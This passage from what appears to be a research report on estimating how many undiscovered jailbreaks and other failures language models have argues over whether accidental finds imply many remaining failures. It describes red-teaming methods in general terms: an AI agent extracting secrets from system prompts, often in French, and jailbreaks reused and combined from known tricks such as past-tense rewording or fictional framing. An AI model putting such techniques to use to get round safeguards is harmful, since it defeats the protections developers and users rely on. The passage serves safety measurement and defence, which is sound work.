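### Two readings of the record

Without a reliable estimate, people have drawn opposite conclusions from the failures already found. Some argue that a great many may remain, because people keep finding them without looking. Nasr noticed the repeated-word failure while working on something else, and Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens the same way. The BlueDot student who inferred a "vast class" of simple jailbreaks had been asking WhatsApp's assistant for poems.

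Accidental finds can't show how many simple failures remain unless we know how likely people are to notice one. A handful of finds among billions of conversations could come from a few failures that people readily notice or from a huge number that they almost never notice. Most of the finders also studied language models and knew what odd behaviour might mean, so they were far from typical users. Meta already knew about the student's main find, which makes it a repeat in Good–Turing estimation and weak evidence against a large number of undiscovered failures.

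The opposing argument is that the record contains only successes, since few people publish simple ideas that failed. The order in which people try things can also distort the record. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes an audit in which an AI agent tried to make models reveal secrets from their hidden instructions. Of its 300 successes, 170 involved a language other than English, usually French. But the agent tried French before other languages and stopped attacking a model once it had the secret, so it tried the others only on models that had resisted French. Someone who saw only the successes would wrongly conclude that French works best.

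*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) gives the best evidence that new jailbreaks largely reuse tricks from earlier ones. The study used language models to extract the "skills", or basic tricks, behind attacks in 32 papers published over two years, and merged similar skills into a compact dictionary. A few skills from earlier attacks could largely account for later ones, and the dictionary explained later attacks better as it covered more earlier skills. Training a model on varied combinations of these skills also made it more resistant to attacks it had not seen.

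If most new jailbreaks reuse old tricks, the number of basic tricks may be modest, but the number of failures could still be large because tricks can be combined. For example, 300 tricks can be combined in threes in about 4.5 million ways. If only one in a thousand of those combinations worked, there would be about 4,500 successful ones. So the people who expect many more failures and the people who see old tricks everywhere could both be right.

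The study is also less informative about simple failures than about elaborate ones. A long attack has many parts that may match earlier work, while a change of tense has only one. Whether past-tense rewording was new in 2024 therefore depends on how broadly the earlier tricks are described. It is new if the dictionary lists only "role-play", but not if it lists "placing a request in a fictional or distant setting". Published papers are a selected sample and probably under-represent simple findings. The study also does not cover failures that are not jailbreaks, such as glitch tokens or Opus 5's invented conversations.

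### Data that would narrow the estimate

Bounty programmes could supply much of the missing information if developers counted duplicate reports. For each report, they would record whether the failure was already known and whether the finder could have known of it. To limit the problem of defining a distinct failure, two engineers could group the same reports separately, using rules written in advance, and publish both results. If one counted 30 failures and the other 80, readers would at least know how much the estimate depends on judgement.

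Capture–recapture would be more informative if the teams were chosen for their different backgrounds. A developer could have security researchers, poets and schoolteachers test the same model without talking to one another. If two teams of security researchers found mostly the same failures, but the poets found almost entirely different ones, an estimate based on the security researchers alone would be too low.

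Logs of failed attempts would show whether a search is running out of failures to find. Suppose two teams each find 35 failures in three weeks. The first finds 20, then 10, then 5, and if its weekly count keeps halving, it will find only about five more. The second finds 12, then 11, then 12, with no sign of slowing. Reporting only the total of 35 would hide this difference. Even a falling count may mean only that a team has run out of its own ideas, so a new team with different habits should repeat the search.

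Some of these data are already public. Anthropic has reported how many attempts its public bounty drew before the release of Fable 5 and how many jailbreaks resulted, but not which plain ideas participants tried. FAR.AI has published how many of its 1,500 fixed attacks failed, though most of them used known techniques. Google has reported how many AI bounty reports led to a fix, but that programme excluded jailbreaks. No major developer appears to publish a duplicate rate for jailbreak reports or a full log of failed attempts. The duplicate rate contains no prompts, so confidentiality is a weak reason to withhold it. A log is more sensitive, because a prompt that fails on one model may work on another, but a developer could describe the ideas tried in general terms.

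Outsiders can make some of these estimates themselves. Williams and colleagues repeated their replay with 100,000 public WildChat conversations for each of three GPT-5-series models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64 per cent of the time. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so a newer public collection would probably give better forecasts.
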